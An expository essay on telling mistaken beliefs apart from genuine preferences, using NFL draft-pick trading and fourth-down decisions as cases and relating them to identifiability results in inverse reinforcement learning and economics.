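Massey and Thaler anticipated the argument about stars. They note that a football team has 53 players, 22 of them starters, so one player makes less difference than in basketball. Great players also come from all over the draft. Peyton Manning was picked first in his year, and Tom Brady was picked 199th in his. And their formula already gives stars a high value. A player in the top percentile is worth more than twice as much as one at the 94th percentile, who is worth twice as much as one at the 72nd.

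Massey and Thaler tested the argument by raising the value of superstars, which they defined as players named to all three of the main all-star teams in a season. About seven players a year qualify. When they raised these players' value by 50 percent, surplus still increased through the first round, by about $22,000 a pick. When they doubled it, the increase was about $16,000 a pick. To justify the trade prices, surplus would have to fall by at least three-quarters over the round.

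Another test avoids putting a dollar value on performance. For every first-round pick from 1991 to 2004, Massey and Thaler found all the pairs of later picks worth 90 to 100 percent of its price on the chart. A team with the first pick, for example, could have traded it for the 14th and 15th, or for the 2nd and 181st. Massey and Thaler then compared how the players performed over their first five seasons.

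Across 8,526 of these hypothetical trades, the team trading down gained an average of 5.4 starts per season. The gain was statistically reliable for 31 of the 32 first-round positions. Trading down led to little or no loss of Pro Bowl selections, which showed no reliable difference for 20 positions, increased for nine and decreased for three. In 61 percent of the trades, the team trading down got more starts without losing any Pro Bowls. In 24 percent, it lost Pro Bowls without gaining starts.

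Two players can start more games than one, so counting both replacements is a poor comparison for a team that needs to fill a single position. Massey and Thaler therefore also compared the original player with only the better of the two. The replacement was better on starts or Pro Bowls, and no worse on the other measure, 48 percent of the time, while the original player was better by the same standard 40 percent of the time. The margin is much narrower, but the replacement also cost almost 50 percent less, and the team still had the other player.

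The number of trades makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All 8,526 trades come from the same 14 drafts, so many involve the same players, and each first-round draft position has only 14 original players. Massey and Thaler allowed for this by clustering their standard errors by draft year. But with only 14 players per position, the test could easily miss a difference in the chance of finding the kind of player who comes along once or twice a decade.

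### What each side counts as elite

Massey and Thaler's tests cover good players at every position, while Brill and Wyner's best-fitting threshold picks out a few quarterbacks. A team that trades down could get just as many Pro Bowl players and still lose its best chance at a great quarterback. The superstar test has a similar weakness. It doubles the value of about seven players a year, but an all-star team usually has one first-choice quarterback, so most of the added value goes to players at other positions.

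Massey and Thaler analyzed wide receivers in detail, because a single statistic captures a receiver's contribution better than a quarterback's, but they add in a footnote that the results are similar for quarterbacks and running backs. This counts against the star explanation for quarterbacks, where it is most plausible. It does not rule the explanation out, because a similar pattern in average surplus could hide a difference in the chance of finding a great quarterback. Quarterbacks are unusual in Massey and Thaler's pay data, earning over 50 percent more than players at the next best-paid position.

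Brill and Wyner's measure has other problems. A second contract can include the teams' own errors, as veterans' pay can in Massey and Thaler's formula. It also doesn't directly measure how much the player helped the team that drafted him while he was still cheap. A threshold of 19.7 percent gives no credit for a defender who is the best in the league for ten years. Because so few players pass it, the estimated chance of finding one at, say, the 20th pick depends heavily on the shape of the curve that Brill and Wyner fitted to everyone else.

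Massey and Thaler acknowledge that trading down might sacrifice some kind of performance they did not measure. They reply that such performance would have to be extremely rare and depend strongly on draft order, and they find little evidence of that dependence. But a rare player could still be valuable enough to justify the price. Whether one is depends on how much a great quarterback adds to a team's chance of a championship, which neither the trade prices nor the counts of starts and Pro Bowls measure.

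Brill and Wyner concede that overconfidence could produce the same pattern of trades. A team that wants the best average result but trusts its scouts too much will overpay for early picks, so the prices alone do not show whether it wants stars or only thinks it can recognise them. Both could be true, and overconfidence does more harm to a team that wants stars. In the example, the team that trusted its scouts too much forecast the top player at 74, which was 9 points too high, and expected an error of only about 4.5 points. It would therefore put his chance of exceeding 75 at 41 percent, five times the real chance of about 8 percent.

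The question was still open in April 2026, when Massey gave a talk titled "Has the Loser's Curse Been Broken?" (announced in Carnegie Mellon University's *Human Behavior and Analytics in the NFL Draft*, 2026).

### Caution on fourth down

Football coaches' fourth-down decisions are another much-studied case of choices that look like errors under one objective and preferences under another. A team has four plays, or downs, to advance the ball ten yards. On the fourth, it can try for the remaining distance ("going for it") or kick. A punt gives the opponent the ball farther back, and a field goal is worth three points. If the team goes for it and fails, the opponent gets the ball where the play ended.

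Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, worked out whether kicking or going for it on fourth down gives a football team the better chance of winning. Using the first quarters of 732 games, he estimated how many points having the ball is worth at each place on the field, counting what both teams go on to score. He then compared the average value of the two choices. Because coaches rarely go for it on fourth down, he estimated the chance of success from third-down plays.

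Coaches kicked far too often by this standard. In their own half of the field, they went for it on only seven of the 512 fourth downs where the analysis favoured doing so. The clearest case is a fourth down two yards from the opponent's goal line, where coaches kicked all nine times. A field goal from there is almost certain to succeed, while a touchdown attempt succeeds about 45 percent of the time. But a touchdown is worth about seven points, and a failed attempt leaves the opponent stuck next to its own goal line, so the attempt is worth making if its chance of success is at least 18 percent.

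Romer was more cautious about his results than many who cite them as evidence of error. Scientific American quotes him qualifying his advice with "If the goal is to win football games". He considered whether fans, owners or coaches might dislike a fall in a team's chances after a failed gamble more than they like a rise after a successful one. For example, a team with one yard to go between the opponent's 35- and 40-yard lines has a 51 percent chance of winning if it punts. If it goes for it, it succeeds 64 percent of the time. Its chance of winning is 57 percent after a success and 47 percent after a failure, or 53.3 percent overall. To be indifferent between the two choices, a coach would have to give losses in the chance of winning about three times as much weight as gains. Romer thought this a very strong preference, but he also thought that an error would have to be large to explain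 the same choices.

*Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the opposite assumption, that coaches choose optimally, and uses data from the 2014 to 2022 seasons to infer what they are optimising. In its model, a coach maximises some quantile of the value that follows the play, not its average. The 0.3 quantile, for example, is the value that the outcome falls below about 30 percent of the time. A coach who maximises a low quantile wants to make the bad outcomes less bad and cares little how good the good ones are.

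Romer's example illustrates this if we treat the punt as worth 51 percent for certain. Going for it fails 36 percent of the time, so its 0.3 quantile is the value after a failure, 47 percent, and a coach who maximises that quantile will punt. Its 0.5 quantile is 57 percent, so a coach who maximises that one will go for it. Sandholtz and colleagues searched for the quantiles that, if maximised, would match the most actual decisions. They found that coaches generally behave as if they maximise low quantiles, and that they accept more risk in the opponent's half of the field than in their own.

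So Romer allows that a cautious coach may be making a mistake, while Sandholtz and colleagues assume that the coach's choices are optimal given his preferences. The preferences they infer are a useful summary of behaviour, but they can't be evidence that the choices are optimal, because the method assumes it. Sandholtz and colleagues acknowledge that a coach's true objective may also include conformity and past experience. They also cite Massey and Thaler's study, which found bias in draft decisions, as evidence that those decisions are sensitive to risk, and so treat the bias as a preference.

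As a check, Sandholtz and colleagues applied their method to the 4th Down Bot, a program that recommends whichever choice gives the best chance of winning. The program has the same objective everywhere on the field, but the method estimated that it was more tolerant of risk in the opponent's half, as it had with coaches. The researchers suggest that better teams may be overrepresented in that half, or that the program's complexity is responsible. Either way, some of what looks like a coach's preference may come from the method, which is a reason to be careful with the inferred preferences.

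The fit is also too easy to improve. When Sandholtz and colleagues let coaches have different risk preferences in three or more groups of situations, they could no longer identify the preferences. Coaches have only three choices, so three groups could simply sort the situations by whether coaches usually punt, kick a field goal or go for it. Adding more groups beyond those three made no difference to the fit. The researchers settled on two groups, one for each half of the field.

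Coaches may also know things that the data leave out. Sandholtz and colleagues cite research showing that "one yard to go" can mean from 2 to 71 inches, and that the real distance affects both what coaches choose and whether they succeed. Models that ignore that distance recommend going for it too often. Romer argues that private information cannot explain the whole gap, because coaches would have to know on most fourth downs that their chances were unusually poor. Later studies still find excessive caution. Goff and Locke (2019), in *Revisiting Romer*, confirmed the gap with data from 2002 to 2013 but found stronger signs than Romer had that attitudes to risk contribute to it.

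Romer proposed a way to tell whether coaches are cautious by mistake or by preference. Better data and analysis should gradually lead them to go for it more often if they are making a mistake, but should not change their behaviour if they prefer caution. Attempts held roughly steady from 2002 to 2006, according to Scientific American, but Sandholtz and colleagues found that tolerance for risk rose between 2014 and 2022, whatever a team's chance of winning. By Romer's test, the rise suggests that at least some of the caution was a mistake. But the test assumes that nothing else about the coach's situation changed, and the public's reaction to a failed attempt may have changed a great deal.

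### When the expert has a different goal from the employer

Coaches may know the odds and still kick because they want to keep their jobs. The Baseline Scenario (2009), an economics blog, observes that when a team goes for it and fails, commentators call it a bad decision even if it was a good one that did not work out. Few people blame a coach for punting. Michael Lewis, who wrote *Moneyball*, made a similar point in an ESPN article quoted in Notre Dame Magazine's *Far Afield*: "It may be excellent football strategy, but it's a risky career move." The magazine adds that most NFL coaches know of Romer's work, which makes ignorance a less convincing explanation.

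Even a coach who cares mostly about winning may punt to avoid blame for a failed attempt. In Romer's example, going for it adds 2.3 percentage points to the chance of winning but fails 36 percent of the time. The coach will punt if the blame matters more to him than a drop of 6.4 percentage points in his chance of winning (2.3 divided by 0.36). A penalty of that size is plausible, since more than a fifth of head coaches lost or left their jobs each year in the period Romer describes.

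Coaches' concern for job security also complicates Romer's test. As analysts and fans came to accept going for it on fourth down, coaches would have been blamed less for failed attempts and would have gone for it more often, even without learning anything new about football. They would also have gone for it more often if they had been correcting a mistake, so the increase alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

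General managers also have private incentives, though their effect is harder to predict. Massey notes that one or two successful picks have made reputations and that spectacular failures have ruined careers. A manager who expects to be famous for a single great pick has reason to value early picks by their chance of producing a star, even if the owner would be better off with two reliable starters. Fear of a conspicuous failure could have the opposite effect on the same manager. Brill and Wyner recognise that job security may affect these decisions. Their right-tail objective could therefore describe quite accurately what general managers want and still be wrong for the team.

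An error and a private incentive need different remedies. Accurate odds should change the choices of a general manager who overestimates the scouts, but they will do little for a coach who already knows the odds and expects to lose his job if the play fails. To change the coach's choices, the owner would have to stop judging him by the result of one play. A program that learned from the coach and assumed he chooses well might infer his goals correctly, including his wish to avoid blame. If it then advised the owner, it would recommend punts that protect a coach's job but lose games the owner wants to win.

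## What choices alone cannot settle

Another thousand trades would not settle whether teams want stars, as Brill and Wyner suggest, or are overconfident, because both explanations predict the trades that teams already make. This is an identification problem, meaning that no amount of the same kind of data could single out one explanation. A model with two players and one buyer shows how the problem arises.

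### Two players and a scouting report

Suppose talent varies around the average with a variance of 1, and each scouting report equals a player's true talent plus a random error with a variance of 3. As in the earlier example of scouts' grades, the right forecast moves only a fraction k of the way from the average towards the report, where k is the variance of talent divided by the variance of the reports:

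k = 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25

The team's expert thinks the error has a variance of only 1, so he moves half of the way, k_e = 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. His calibration slope is 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5.

Each unit of talent is worth w = 10 to the team. Two players are available, and their reports differ by 2. The expert expects their talent to differ by 1, so he will pay 10 extra for the higher-rated player. The difference to expect is really 0.5, which is worth 5. In symbols, the expert's rule is

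payment = w × k_e × difference between the reports

An observer who sees the reports and the payments can work out that the expert pays 5 for each unit of difference. Other pairs of players, with larger or smaller differences, only confirm that rate. But the rate is the product w × k_e, and many combinations of w and k_e give 5.

| Value of a unit of talent (w) | Fraction of the way the expert moves (k_e) | Error variance the expert believes in | Payment for a difference of 2 |
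|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 (reports are perfect) | 10 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 (overconfident) | 10 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 3 (correct) | 10 |
| 40 | 0.125 | 7 (underconfident) | 10 |

These four experts would make identical offers for every pair of players. A program that assumes rational expectations will select the expert with correct beliefs. It divides 5 by the correct fraction, 0.25, and infers that w = 20. In this model the inferred value is always the true value divided by the calibration slope, so with a slope of 0.5 it is twice the true value.

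The same thing can happen when people compare chatbot replies. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models raters with limited attention. Leaving aside any default tendency to favour one side, the log-odds that a rater picks the better reply equal the rater's attention multiplied by the difference in quality. Log-odds of 0.1 mean the rater picks the better reply about 52 percent of the time. That rate could come from full attention (1) to a tiny difference (0.1), or from very little attention (0.05) to a large one (2). A standard reward model scores the two replies as nearly equal in both cases. Xing proves that no statistical method can separate attention from quality using comparisons alone.

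### What happens when the scouting improves

In the setting where it learned, the program does no worse than the expert. It values talent at 20, forecasts correctly, and pays 20 × 0.25 × 2 = 10, the same amount he pays. Then the team hires better scouts, whose errors have a variance of only 1, which raises k to 0.5. The right payment for a difference of 2 is now 10 × 0.5 × 2 = 10, but the program pays 20 × 0.5 × 2 = 20.

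The expert would do better than that. If he still believes the error variance is 1, he is now correct and pays 10. If he understates the new variance by a factor of three, as he did the old one, he moves three-quarters of the way and pays 15. An imitator that kept the old rate would also pay 10, but only by luck. If the scouts had instead become worse, with an error variance of 9, the right payment would have been 2. The imitator would still have paid 10, and the program would have paid 4.

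Watching the expert in both settings does not by itself determine w. Suppose he understates the variance by a factor of three each time. He then pays 5 per unit of difference with the old scouts and 7.5 with the new ones. Correct beliefs would imply w = 20 in the old setting and w = 15 in the new one, so the program could rule out correct beliefs with a constant w. But a value of 10 fits if the expert moves 0.5 and then 0.75 of the way, and a value of 20 fits if he moves 0.25 and then 0.375. Each new setting adds one payment rate and one unknown belief. The two rates do give w = 10 if the programmer also assumes, without evidence from the payments, that the expert understates the variance by the same factor everywhere.

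### Any reward function can fit any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves a much more general version of this result. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is the process, including any biases, that turns R into behaviour. The behaviour is a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. A planner and reward function fit the person if p(R) = π. In the scouting model, w belongs to the reward function and k_e to the planner.

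Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the person's whole policy and how the world responds to each action. This observer can already predict everything the person will do, so watching for longer would add nothing.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. The planner that produces π for every reward function proves this. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function until the observer assumes something about the planner. They see this as a case of David Hume's point that statements about what is the case do not, on their own, imply what ought to be.

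A machine with no information about the reward function cannot guarantee low regret by acting cautiously, either. Regret is the gap between the best reward the machine could have achieved and the reward it did achieve. Whatever the machine does, under some reward function its regret will be at least half the largest possible. For example, suppose one of two buttons is worth 1 and the other −1, and the machine has no information about which is which. Pressing the wrong button gives a regret of 2, the largest possible. Tossing a coin to choose gives an average reward of 0 and so an average regret of 1, and no strategy can guarantee less.

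Some of the pairs that fit are absurd. The table applies four of them to a football team.

| Supposed reward function | Supposed planner | What a program given that reward function would do |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Makes the team's choices whatever the reward function | Anything at all |
| 1 for each choice the team makes, 0 for any other | Takes the highest immediate reward | Copy the team |
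| −1 for each choice the team makes, 0 for any other | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Anything except what the team does |
| The team's true reward function with the sign reversed | The team's true planner, working from the reverse of whatever reward function it receives | As much harm to the team as possible |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs in the top three rows degenerate. The pair in the bottom row is the most worrying because it keeps all the detail of the team's real goals but reverses them. In the scouting model, it corresponds to w = −10 and k_e = −0.5, an expert who wants untalented players and takes every report to mean the opposite of what it says. The product of w and k_e is still 5, so he makes the same offers as the others.

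### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule does not eliminate the absurd pairs. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing.

If a planner and reward function fit, applying one to the other yields the policy. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs are about as simple as a pair can be, because they add to the policy only a reward function that is zero everywhere, or a line that checks whether an action matches what the team does. The reversed pair is about as simple as the true one, since it differs only by two minus signs.

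These results depend on the computer language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair takes one character to write and everything else takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If the measure also counts running time, the explanation that the team wants nothing still scores well, because its planner takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs. But a programmer could divide all situations into two groups and use a different degenerate pair for each, which spreads the complexity over the planner and the reward function.

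Armstrong and Mindermann prove that absurd explanations can be simple, but they offer only qualitative arguments and a conjecture that the true explanation is more complicated. One argument is that a sensible account of human error must contain a lot of detail. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to give the size of every such effect. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational, and the same person may answer differently when the questions come in a different order. They argue that the true explanation must therefore contain a great deal of information that the behaviour does not.

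This part of the argument is open to challenge, because it requires the true pair to be more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour, not just complicated. If people pursue goals by flawed methods, the shortest program might work in the same way, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one. The argument may also prove too much, since a "law of physics" that listed every event in history would fit all the evidence, yet few physicists would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

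The challenge succeeds against the conjecture, which remains unproved, but it is weaker against the reversed pair. Under the usual simplicity weighting, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's weight. If two minus signs added ten bits, the true pair would be about a thousand times more probable than its reverse. But in a language built around minimising costs, as much of control engineering is, the true pair might be the one that needs the minus signs. The comparison with physics is also limited, because a physicist who only wants predictions can ignore the difference between two explanations that predict the same events, whereas a program that will act on the reward function cannot.

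Preferring the simpler explanation fails in a more ordinary way in the scouting model. The program needs only one number, w = 20, to describe an expert with correct beliefs, because it already knows the true error variance. It needs two numbers to describe the overconfident expert, w = 10 and the error variance he believes in. Both descriptions fit perfectly, so a program that prefers the simpler one will conclude that the expert makes no mistakes and will estimate the value of talent at twice its true level.

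### Real people are not arbitrary planners

An obvious reply to these theorems is that nobody needs to consider every planner. Psychologists know a good deal about how people make mistakes, and general managers do not treat bad scouting reports as good ones.

The scouting model shows how much this reply achieves. Suppose the observer assumes that the expert is never underconfident and never thinks the reports are better than perfect. Then k_e lies between 0.25 and 1, so w lies between 5 and 20. This rules out the reversed pair and others like it, but the highest possible w is still four times the lowest, and the expert could still be either calibrated or overconfident. If studies of similar experts showed that k_e is between 0.4 and 0.6, w would lie between 8.3 and 12.5. That would be accurate enough for many purposes, but the improvement would come entirely from the studies.

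In the scouting model, the behaviour is consistent with perfect rationality. Assuming that people are as close to rational as their behaviour allows would therefore give w = 20, although it would also exclude the reversed pair.

Opposite goals can produce the same choice even without a strange planner. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob is unlikely to have four tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and infer from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he will. These two reward functions are opposites, but in both cases calling is sensible given what Alice believes.

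In practice we could find out what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but add that interpreting her behaviour in that game already requires assuming a great deal about how people's actions relate to their wishes. They give a similar explanation for why people often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, which might seem to refute the theorems. The theorems apply to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions about what counts as an error or a value "normative assumptions". One example is the judgement that a team which pays 10 for a player worth 5 in expected wins has made a mistake, rather than merely shown how much it enjoys owning the player.

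The theorems are compatible with success in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak assumptions and enough data will be sufficient, and they mention an early attempt that starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to a person's systematic errors. The theorems exclude only methods that make no such assumptions, and a method that appears to make none probably assumes that the expert is right.

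### The economists' version

Economists reached a similar conclusion even though they assumed that people plan rationally. In their models, a person has a reward function, beliefs about what will follow from each action, and a discount factor, which is the weight on next year's rewards relative to this year's. The person chooses actions that maximise expected reward. Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour does not determine all three. With ten possible situations and three actions, the probabilities of each action in each situation give 20 independent numbers. By Rawat and Rust's count, the reward function, beliefs and discount factor together contain 321 numbers.

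Massey and Thaler estimate that teams in the NFL draft discount future picks at 136 percent a year, which means they treat a pick next year as worth about 42 percent of the same pick now. A very impatient manager would trade at that rate. So would a fairly patient one who values next year's pick at 85 percent of this year's but sees only an even chance of still having his job, since 0.85 × 0.5 is about 0.42. Trades alone cannot distinguish these two managers, because they reveal only the product of a manager's patience and his belief about his chance of keeping his job.

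Economists usually deal with the problem by adding restrictions. They assume rational expectations, take the discount factor as known, and either give the reward function a simple form or fix the reward of one action in every situation, for instance by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if this last restriction is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. A researcher can get a perfect fit simply by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. The resulting model is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's team that wants only to make the choices it makes.

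Some ambiguity remains even when the researcher knows the person's beliefs and discount factor. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a result that Magnac and Thesmar published in 2002. If two reward functions produce the same behaviour under the same beliefs and discounting, they differ only by an amount that depends on the person's situation and cancels out over time. For example, a reward function might add 10 points when a team requests trade talks and subtract 10 once the talks begin. If every request leads to talks and the delay is negligible, these extra points change no decisions. If rival teams then start to refuse half of the requests, the team still gains 10 points for each request but loses them only half the time, so a program using this reward function will overvalue requests by 5 points. Two reward functions that fit equally well in the old environment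 now lead to different behaviour.

Rawat and Rust report that researchers can remove most of this ambiguity by observing the person in two environments that work differently enough. But their result assumes that the person chooses well in both. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the ambiguity caused by irrationality may remain no matter how many tasks the observer watches, as it did with the two sets of scouts.

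Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about new conditions are the same under every explanation that fits the expert's choices. In the scouting model, every row of the table of experts has the expert paying 20 for a difference of 4 between reports from the old scouts, so an observer can be sure of that choice but still cannot say what the expert should have paid.

Some choices separate wants from beliefs, provided that the chooser maximises expected value. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), a paper in decision theory, gives a procedure that starts with choices between options whose payoffs are certain. Beliefs cannot affect those choices, so the choices identify the chooser's values, and choices between uncertain options then identify the beliefs. No prospect in the draft is certain enough for this procedure, but if the expert could bid on two players whose talent everyone knew exactly,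 he would pay 10 for each unit of difference between them. The observer would learn that w = 10 and could divide 5 by 10 to find k_e.

### Why more demonstrations do not help

More data usually makes an estimate more accurate. In the scouting model it makes the program more certain of the wrong value. Suppose the expert's payments for a difference of 2 vary randomly around 10 with a standard deviation of 4. The program divides each payment by 0.5 to infer w, so an estimate from one trade has an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 8. A 95 percent range centred on 20 would then run from about 4 to 36, which includes the correct value of 10. With 100 trades, the range would be about 18.4 to 21.6, and with 10,000 it would be 19.8 to 20.2. The average squared error after n trades is

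10² + 8² ÷ n

The second term shrinks towards zero as the trades accumulate, while the first stays at 100.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound with the same structure for IRL. Their program chooses the environments in which it watches an expert and tries to learn a reward function that works well in all of them. If the expert behaves as the program assumes, the loss from using the learned reward function falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. If the expert is slightly mistaken about the goal, or more or less random than the program assumes, the bound gains a constant term that more demonstrations cannot remove. This term is proportional to how far the expert's behaviour falls short of the best possible.

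Their example of a wrongly assumed level of randomness closely resembles the scouting model. An expert whose β is twice what the program assumes behaves exactly like an expert with the assumed β and rewards twice as large. The program therefore learns rewards twice as large as the true ones, much as it learned w = 20. Small mismatches do little harm because the bound on the added loss grows with the square of the mismatch. The bound for a 20 percent mismatch is four times the bound for a 10 percent one.

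Villin and colleagues conclude that the learned reward function will transfer about as well as the expert does. This holds only if a single reward function, close to the true one, explains the expert's behaviour in every environment the program watches. Overconfidence can violate this condition. With the old scouts, the overconfident expert behaves like a calibrated expert who values talent at 20, but with the new scouts he behaves like one who values it at 10 or 15, depending on whether he adjusts his beliefs. No single value fits both settings, so the program that learned only from the old one paid 20 with the new scouts, when the expert would have paid 10 or 15.

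Choosing the demonstrations more cleverly does not solve the problem either. In simulations, Villin and colleagues' method learned an equally transferable reward function from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. But the simulated expert behaved exactly as the program assumed. With an overconfident expert and a single team of scouts, a more efficient method would still arrive at w = 20, just after fewer trades.

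## Gathering evidence that separates error from preference

In the scouting model, an expert's payments reveal only the product of how much he values talent (w) and how far he trusts the scouting reports (k_e). An observer who can measure either one separately can work out the other. The strongest evidence comes from asking the expert for forecasts and later comparing them with how the players turn out.

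### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

Suppose the expert writes down a forecast for every prospect before the draft. Players he forecasts to be 1 unit above average turn out to be only 0.5 above on average. Scoring many such forecasts gives his calibration slope, 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5, without any assumption about what he wants. Multiplying the program's inferred w of 20 by this slope gives the right answer, 10.

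A larger sample of forecasts helps here, whereas a larger sample of trades did not. In the model, the talent of players with the same forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.87. A team that scored 224 forecasts, one for each pick in a seven-round draft, would usually find a slope between about 0.39 and 0.61, and so estimate w at between 7.7 and 12.3. Ten drafts would narrow the range for w to between 9.3 and 10.7. But the team might have to wait five years to learn how good each player was.

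The test assumes that the expert acts on the forecasts he writes down. Massey and Thaler report that scouts predict stardom too often, but general managers make the trades, and they may already discount the scouts' forecasts. If the scouts double every difference between players and the general manager halves it, their forecasts will have a slope of 0.5 and his a slope of 1. Applying the scouts' slope to the value inferred from his trades would then halve a value that was already right.

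Careless records can also make a good forecaster look overconfident. Suppose the written forecasts differ from the expert's real forecasts by random slips, and the slips have a quarter of the variance of the real forecasts. A perfectly calibrated expert would then appear to have a slope of 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 instead of 1. Asking for each forecast twice would let a researcher estimate the size of the slips and allow for them. Dropping players who fail and leave the league also lowers the slope, because it removes more of the low forecasts than the high ones.

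Even a perfect estimate of the slope corrects only the expert's beliefs about talent. Suppose he pays 5 for each unit of difference between reports, but 2 of that is for the publicity that a highly rated player brings. A unit of talent is then worth only 6 to him (3 ÷ 0.5), but the correction still gives 10 (5 ÷ 0.5).

### Bets and side choices

Forecasters may lose nothing by being wrong, so economists often prefer to infer beliefs from bets. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) propose starting with bets for money, where what a person wants is obvious because almost everyone prefers more money to less. A person's bets on an event then show how likely they think it is. If that belief is wrong, the researcher builds a theory of the mistake and uses it to interpret choices where what the person wants is not obvious.

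They describe a betting procedure that rewards honesty. The person names a price q between 0 and 1, and the experimenter then draws a price r at random. If r is below q, the person gets a bet that pays $1 with probability 1 − r if the event happens. Otherwise, the person gets a bet that pays $1 with probability r if it does not happen. Someone who thinks the event has probability p does better with the first bet when

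p × (1 − r) > (1 − p) × r

which simplifies to p > r. The best policy is therefore to name q = p. The only prize is a dollar, and the prices change only the chance of winning it, so a taste for risk does not distort the answer.

This procedure would distinguish the four experts who made identical offers in the scouting model. Suppose each expert prices a bet that the higher-rated of two players, whose reports differ by 2, will turn out to be better. The expert who thinks the reports are perfect names a price of 1, the overconfident expert 0.84, the calibrated one 0.66, and the underconfident one 0.57. An observer who knows the model can infer k_e from each price, and then w from k_e and the payments, before anyone has played a game. The observer still needs outcomes to learn which expert is right.

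Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of a person who bets on coin flips. She names 0.5 for tails before any flips, 0.55 after six heads in a row, and 0.45 after six tails. The most plausible explanation is that she believes in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is "due" after a run of heads. An economist could still insist that her beliefs are accurate and she enjoys betting on a change, but that is much less plausible.

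Recognising the mistake then helps reveal what she wants. In Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), a similar person has just seen a coin land heads three times. For the next flip, she prefers a bet that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. When she has seen no flips, she takes the larger amounts. An observer who assumed that she knew the odds would be puzzled, because she seems to want less fruit. But if she thinks tails is due, she is giving up a piece of fruit for a better chance of oranges, so she must like oranges more than apples.

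The method depends on money being worth the same to the person whether or not the event happens. This may not hold for a general manager who expects to lose his job if the player fails. If a dollar is worth twice as much to him in that case, he will hedge by betting partly against his own player. The overconfident expert would then name 0.72 instead of 0.84 and look much closer to the correct 0.66 than he is. Pride could instead lead him to name a higher probability than he believes. A researcher can reduce both problems by asking for bets on other teams' players, although the general manager may be less overconfident about those.

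People can also be wrong about their own future feelings. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which people addicted to heroin bid for a future dose of a substitute drug. Those who had recently had a dose bid significantly less than those who were craving one, even though both groups bid for the same future situation. A team that trades up because it dreads missing a superstar could make a similar error. The regret would be real, but if the team overestimates how long it would last, it would give up too much to avoid it.

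### Changing what the expert knows

If false beliefs cause a choice, correcting them should change it. In the scouting model, a researcher could tell the expert that the variance of the scouts' errors is 3, not 1. If he values talent at 10 and believes the researcher, his offer for a difference of 2 will fall from 10 to 5. An expert who values talent at 20 and already knew the true variance will keep offering 10. Giving the information to a random half of the experts also rules out the effect of other changes over time, which Romer's test for football coaches could not do.

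An unchanged choice is only weak evidence of a preference, because people often fail to absorb what they are told. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes a two-page survey that explained to employees how their employer would match their retirement savings. The employees were old enough to withdraw the money without a penalty, so they were turning down free money by not joining the plan, but the survey did not lead them to join. A researcher should therefore ask the expert for new forecasts after providing the information. If the forecasts change but the choice doesn't, a preference becomes more likely. If the forecasts don't change either, the experiment can't show whether the choice reflects a preference or an error.

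An expert who changes his choice after seeing the odds may also be doing so for reasons other than correcting an error. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied American bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 50 percent in marginal cases. Albright finds this consistent with judges having less to fear from a visible mistake if an algorithm advised it. Likewise, a general manager who has always wanted to trade down might do so once the league published the odds, because he could use them to defend the trade. It would be better to give him the odds privately and without advice.

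Large effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants, with or without an estimate of their risk of reoffending. According to the checklist, the estimates lowered the probability of incarceration from 59.5 to 44.4 percent for affluent defendants and raised it from 45.8 to 61.2 percent for relatively poor ones. With equal numbers of each, the average would hardly have moved, and a researcher might have wrongly concluded that the judges already knew the risks.

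Information can also change the choice of an expert who was behaving sensibly. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2015) ask which apparent mistakes could come from a reasonable judgment that more information wasn't worth acquiring. A team might skip a study of its scouts' accuracy because the study is expensive, yet change its offers if given the results for free. The change would show that its old payments were a poor guide to w, which is what the program needs to detect, but it wouldn't show that the team had been irrational.

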